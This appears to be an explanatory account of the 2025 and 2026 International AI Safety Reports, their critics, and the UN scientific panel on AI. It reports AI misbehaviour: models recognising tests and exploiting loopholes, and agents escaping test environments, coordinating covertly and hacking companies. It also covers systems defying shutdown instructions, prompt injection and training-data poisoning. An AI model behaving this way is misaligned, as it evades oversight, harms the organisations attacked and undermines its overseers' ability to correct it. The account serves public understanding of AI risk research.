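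He also accused the report of confusing safety with reliability. A facial recognition system that never makes a mistake can still be dangerous, because it is very useful to someone who wants to persecute a minority. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but they can be part of a safe system because pilots also have live measurements and training for sudden changes.

Another objection was about who is to blame for malfunctions. The report classes the harm they cause as unintended because the user didn't mean to cause it. Dobbe replied that once a type of malfunction is well known, the developer can foresee it, even if the user can't. Talking about users' intentions may shift responsibility onto people who couldn't have prevented the harm.

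Dobbe's most far-reaching argument uses what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software isn't limited by the strength of materials, as physical machines are, so developers keep adding functions and patching problems until nobody understands the result. General-purpose AI is an extreme case, because its developers can't explain how it works and expect other companies to build products on it. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical services would do better with simpler, purpose-built systems.

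Bengio and colleagues introduced system safety at the start of their chapter on managing risk, with a definition that covers "organisational structures, and human factors". They also described how competition and companies' private information make risks harder to manage. Dobbe acknowledged all of this but argued that the report gives system safety too little attention. He seems to be right, since the executive summary leaves it out and most of the methods in the chapter apply to models or the software around them.

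The charge about reliability is weaker. His main evidence is a sentence saying that no current method can "reliably prevent" even overtly unsafe behaviour, but "reliably" there describes the methods. Bengio and colleagues also gave a third of their classification to malicious use, where harm often arises because the AI does exactly what its user wants. Facial recognition is a poor test of the report because Pouget and colleagues list it among the technologies outside the report's scope.

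Dobbe also complained that the report lists its risks without explaining how the contributors chose them or whether the list is complete. This is a fair criticism, because although the project's rules gave the Chair the final say on scope, it isn't clear why these risks made the list and others didn't.

His own weather example counts against his claim of an oxymoron. If good procedures can make up for an unreliable forecast, they might also make up for an unreliable general-purpose model. But a forecast can go wrong in only a few ways, which airlines can prepare for, whereas nobody can list the ways a general-purpose model might fail. That is a good reason to keep such models out of a control room, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of jobs where a person can easily check the output.

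Bengio and three of the report's senior advisers, Russell, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake, have since called for a broader idea of safety too. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), they joined former heads of state in saying that AI safety "must be broadened" to include social, political and economic impact. The statement doesn't mention Dobbe, and many others had argued the same, so it isn't evidence that he persuaded them.

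### Too alarmed or too cautious

Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser, set out a much less alarmed view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay written with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay is about AI in general, not the report. They expected AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discussed, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They reasoned that organisations don't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable on less important ones, so a system that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail early.

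The obvious difficulty is that a system might behave well during the trial period and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that leading models had already shown some deception, but considered it an engineering problem that better testing could handle. Russell and others who worry about loss of control doubt that testing could handle it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misuse was similar to Dobbe's. A criminal might use AI to search social media for targets and then write each one a convincing email. The model can't distinguish an email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so the main defences have to be outside the model, in spam filters, browsers and staff training. Dobbe concluded that critical services should often avoid general-purpose AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought that stronger versions of familiar defences could be enough.

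They also thought experts were unlikely to reach a consensus on AI risk, but they recommended more work to synthesise evidence. Kapoor, who had led the report's section on open models, praised the report in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) for bringing together people with "wildly different opinions". He said that even setting out where they disagree is useful because it shows where more research is needed.

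In *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, Knott said the report was too timid. He called it "really good" on the science and on the politics and economics of safety, but wanted it to advise governments on new laws, transparency requirements and funding for regulators. Where Bengio and colleagues wrote that evaluators need expertise, resources and access to information, he commented, "Okay, so ask for these things!" He was in effect objecting to the report's mandate, which ruled out policy recommendations. Without that rule, the report would have been more useful to governments that already wanted to regulate, but probably much harder for 30 countries to support.

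Some of the report's contributors called for action on AI outside the report. In October 2025 Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, signed a call to ban the development of superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The call had more than 1,000 signatories, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Hinton doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the report. Russell was still pressing governments to act in February 2026, when he told a conference in Paris that AI systems' behaviour and test results were "flashing warning signals", according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

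### Coverage in Germany and use in policy

German coverage of the 2025 report that mentions Schölkopf is hard to find. DFKI's press release *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) highlights the role of Krüger, Germany's member of the Expert Advisory Panel. *ELLIS Institute PIs tragen bei zum International AI Safety Report 2026* does name Schölkopf, but it is the German version of an announcement by his own institute, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, about the following year's edition.

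There is also little evidence that the report changed policy in 2025. The most likely place to find it is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Experts were still drafting the code when the report came out, and Dobbe noted that Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Bengio could easily have brought the report's evidence into the code, but he knew this research before he chaired either the report or the working group, so similarities between the two texts wouldn't show that the code's drafters had relied on the report.

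## The second edition and Schölkopf's appointment to the UN panel, October 2025 to December 2026

In autumn 2025 Bengio's group published two short "key updates" because AI was changing too fast for an annual report to keep up. The first, in October, covered capabilities and the risks that came with them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in November, reviewed the safeguards that developers use and listed Schölkopf among 23 senior advisers.

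Safeguards had improved, but determined attackers could still get past them. Developers reported a slow fall in successful prompt injections, which are inputs designed to get round a model's protections. Attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. Researchers found that 250 malicious documents hidden in the training data could be enough to make a model of any size misbehave in response to a particular prompt. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

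### Who advised and who wrote

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on 3 February 2026. It lists 24 senior advisers, eight fewer than the year before. They include Schölkopf and the six others who joined when he did. Russell and Narayanan, who disagree about loss of control, also stayed.

The second edition explains the advisers' work better than the 2024 rules did. Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers, the chapter leads and Bengio considered the comments and made changes "where appropriate". Senior advisers now had a defined place in the process and a full draft to comment on, which the 2024 rules had not guaranteed. They still had no vote, and the writing team kept full discretion over the content.

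Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, up from 14. The informal reviewers included Roel Dobbe, one of the sharper critics of the 2025 report.

Maksym Andriushchenko, Schölkopf's colleague in Tübingen, contributed much more directly to the text. He was one of three chapter leads and, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, oversaw the sections on current and future capabilities. He had also been in the writing group for the November update. Chapter leads helped decide which comments to accept, whereas Schölkopf could only comment. Of the two, Andriushchenko is therefore the researcher to associate with the 2026 report's figures on AI progress, although the usual disclaimer about individual views applies to him too.

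### A narrower report

Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2025 report had covered six systemic risks, and the new one covers two: effects on jobs and on human autonomy, such as people's tendency to trust AI outputs without checking them. The group reasoned that the evidence dilemma is worst where scientists know least, and that a new UN panel would look at AI's broader effects on society.

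This choice meant that some well-documented harms, such as biased outputs, were dropped. The "emerging" risks that stayed in still included harms that were already occurring, such as scams and sexual images made without consent. Cyber attacks also stayed in, and the evidence for them had grown. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

The most awkward new finding was that, during 2025, it became more common for models to distinguish safety tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A test before release is informative only if the model behaves the same way afterwards, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the model was in use. The cow on the beach, from Schölkopf's research, is a simpler version of this problem. A model that can recognise a test is harder to deal with, because more varied tests don't help if it recognises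 those too.

Users could also misjudge how much AI helped them. In one study, software developers believed AI was making them more productive, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks.

Biological weapons were the clearest case of companies acting before the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each released models in 2025 with extra protections, including tighter security and real-time monitoring, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. The tests had not shown that a novice would succeed, and it remained unclear how much of an obstacle getting the materials would be. The companies took the possibility seriously, but their precautions are poor evidence of how large the danger was.

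For the years to 2030, Bengio and colleagues used four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can use a computer but struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
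| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though mostly not at physical ones | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues considered all four plausible and gave no probabilities for them. They cited a pilot study on a related question, whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts put the chance at 20%, while generalist forecasters with strong records put it at 8%. If AI systems became better than human researchers at month-long projects, the generalists put it at 18%.

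The chapter also contains two quite different figures for training compute. It could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, or about 3,000-fold if the recent trend of fivefold growth a year continued. The first figure is three years of that growth and the second is about five:

$$5^3 = 125, \qquad 5^5 = 3{,}125$$

The discrepancy probably comes from different start and end dates rather than a dispute about the trend. It matters more than the rounding in the 2025 report because a reader who picks the wrong figure will be off by a factor of about 25.

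### Reception and the absence of the United States

PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) presented the findings as material for the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted later in February. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the report, and the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked for fair access to computing power and data. The second edition, which was narrower, dropped the 2025 edition's separate section on the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research.

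Two of the writers, Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, later presented the work at a seminar that China Daily covered. Clare said the group had gained "a lot more empirical evidence we can actually rely upon" since the 2023 summit.

Most of the political attention went to the absence of the US from the countries that nominated members of the Expert Advisory Panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations, including China, that each nominated a member, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD. The November update had referred to 30 countries, which would fit a late American withdrawal, though 30 may just be a round number.

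Bengio said the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. The US gave no public reason. It may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been pulling out of international projects in general, as it had just done with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The second explanation seems more likely, since the US also opposed the UN's AI panel that month, before the panel had written anything. The report doesn't depend on American money or approval, so the lack of US backing made little practical difference to it. But most of the leading developers are American, so the US government was the one best placed to act on the findings.

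### What the rest of 2026 overtook

The 2026 report used evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it were soon out of date, most clearly its figures on the length of tasks AI agents could complete. On one set of well-specified software tasks, the best agents succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert about 30 minutes. That length had been doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend held, agents would manage tasks of several hours by 2027 or 2028, and of several days by 2030.

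The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which came out in July, already cited a faster range, with a doubling every four to seven months. Starting from 30 minutes, one year of growth at the slow and fast ends of that range gives:

$$30 \times 2^{12/7} \approx 98 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 30 \times 2^{12/4} = 240 \text{ minutes}$$

By December 2026, the best public agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress was clearly faster than the February projection, although the comparison isn't strict because "often" is a looser standard than 80% on a fixed set of tasks. AI systems also solved several famous open mathematical problems during 2026, although Bengio and colleagues had reported that most experts thought AI could not solve those requiring novel insight.

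The other big change was that agents got out of the environments where companies were testing them. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) described how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal systems and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It later emerged that the agents had communicated with one another beforehand. Members of Congress demanded urgent action.

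In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. The July attack doesn't strictly refute this, because their definition requires that there be no clear way to regain control, and OpenAI was able to stop and investigate. But the 2025 report had listed hacking and deception among the relevant abilities, and agents had now used both outside a laboratory exercise, so systems were closer to causing loss of control than a reader in February would have thought.

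On 11 September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* offered some hypotheses about the causes. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals and trying to survive. They then train it by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, completed tasks and responses that human raters like. A system trained this way tends to choose whatever actions earn rewards, including ones its developers never meant to reward. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, as the 2025 report had noted, and Bengio added that working with other agents helps too when their goals overlap. He expected such behaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

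Bengio's account fits the incidents, but he proposed it after they had happened. He also gives two explanations for self-preservation, imitation and reward, which predict much the same behaviour. As with Schölkopf's storks, collecting more incidents won't show which is right. Researchers would have to intervene, for example by training otherwise similar models without one or the other. Bengio also co-leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on a different way of building AI. Because his conclusion favours his own research programme, there is more reason to test it with such an experiment, though the connection is no reason to reject it.

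### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may also write shorter briefs. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel covers only non-military AI, makes no rules and does not prescribe policy. Governments discuss its findings at a new annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

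More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, then proposed a list that balanced expertise, region and gender. He announced it on 4 February 2026, a day after the safety report came out (ELLIS, 2026). The list included Schölkopf, Bengio and Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist. Ludermir is the only other panel member who is a senior adviser to the 2026 report.

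The General Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, so no country voted on Schölkopf individually. The US and Paraguay voted against it. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The British representative supported the panel but urged its members to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. The members' three-year term runs until 11 February 2029. They elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March.

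Schölkopf therefore works with Bengio on two assessments, in different roles:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who appointed him | Bengio, as Chair | The General Assembly, on Guterres's proposal |
| His role | One of 24 advisers who comment on a draft | One of 40 members who are jointly responsible for the text |
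| Stated link between the text and his views | None; the text need not represent any contributor's view | Members broadly agree with the findings but need not endorse every point |

ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Scientific Director Bernhard Schölkopf Joins UN Global AI Panel* describes him as "representing Germany", which is misleading because panel members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists a second German, Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) confirms that Antonio Krüger is still Germany's representative on the safety report.

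Schölkopf doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the appointment. The ELLIS Institute quoted Guterres instead, and MPI-IS, Schölkopf's Max Planck institute, credited him with "a commitment to ethical AI research" but did not quote him. The March 2025 video portrait is his latest known public statement on AI risk.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The members wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking, and that some systems in laboratory settings had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. They also adopted the term "evidence dilemma". The text is close to the safety report on these subjects, which is unsurprising because Bengio leads both.

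Much of the rest of the panel's report covers subjects that the safety report had dropped or never treated at length, including human rights, children's safety and the environment. The panel also gave more space than the safety report to inequality and to benefits such as earlier detection of breast cancer. According to the panel, the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel's report informed the first Global Dialogue, for which the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

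Critics attacked both the panel's language and its funding. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the panel defined AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design and train them. He feared that laws based on such a definition would let developers escape responsibility. Dobbe made a similar complaint about the 2025 report's definition of a system. Salvaggio is right about the definition, though he acknowledged that the panel elsewhere named design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm.

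In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN requires members to disclose their own interests, but this does not resolve concerns about who pays for the panel's work. Some members also work for AI developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Such companies can review drafts of the safety report, but nobody from them is on its 2026 writing team.

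The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.
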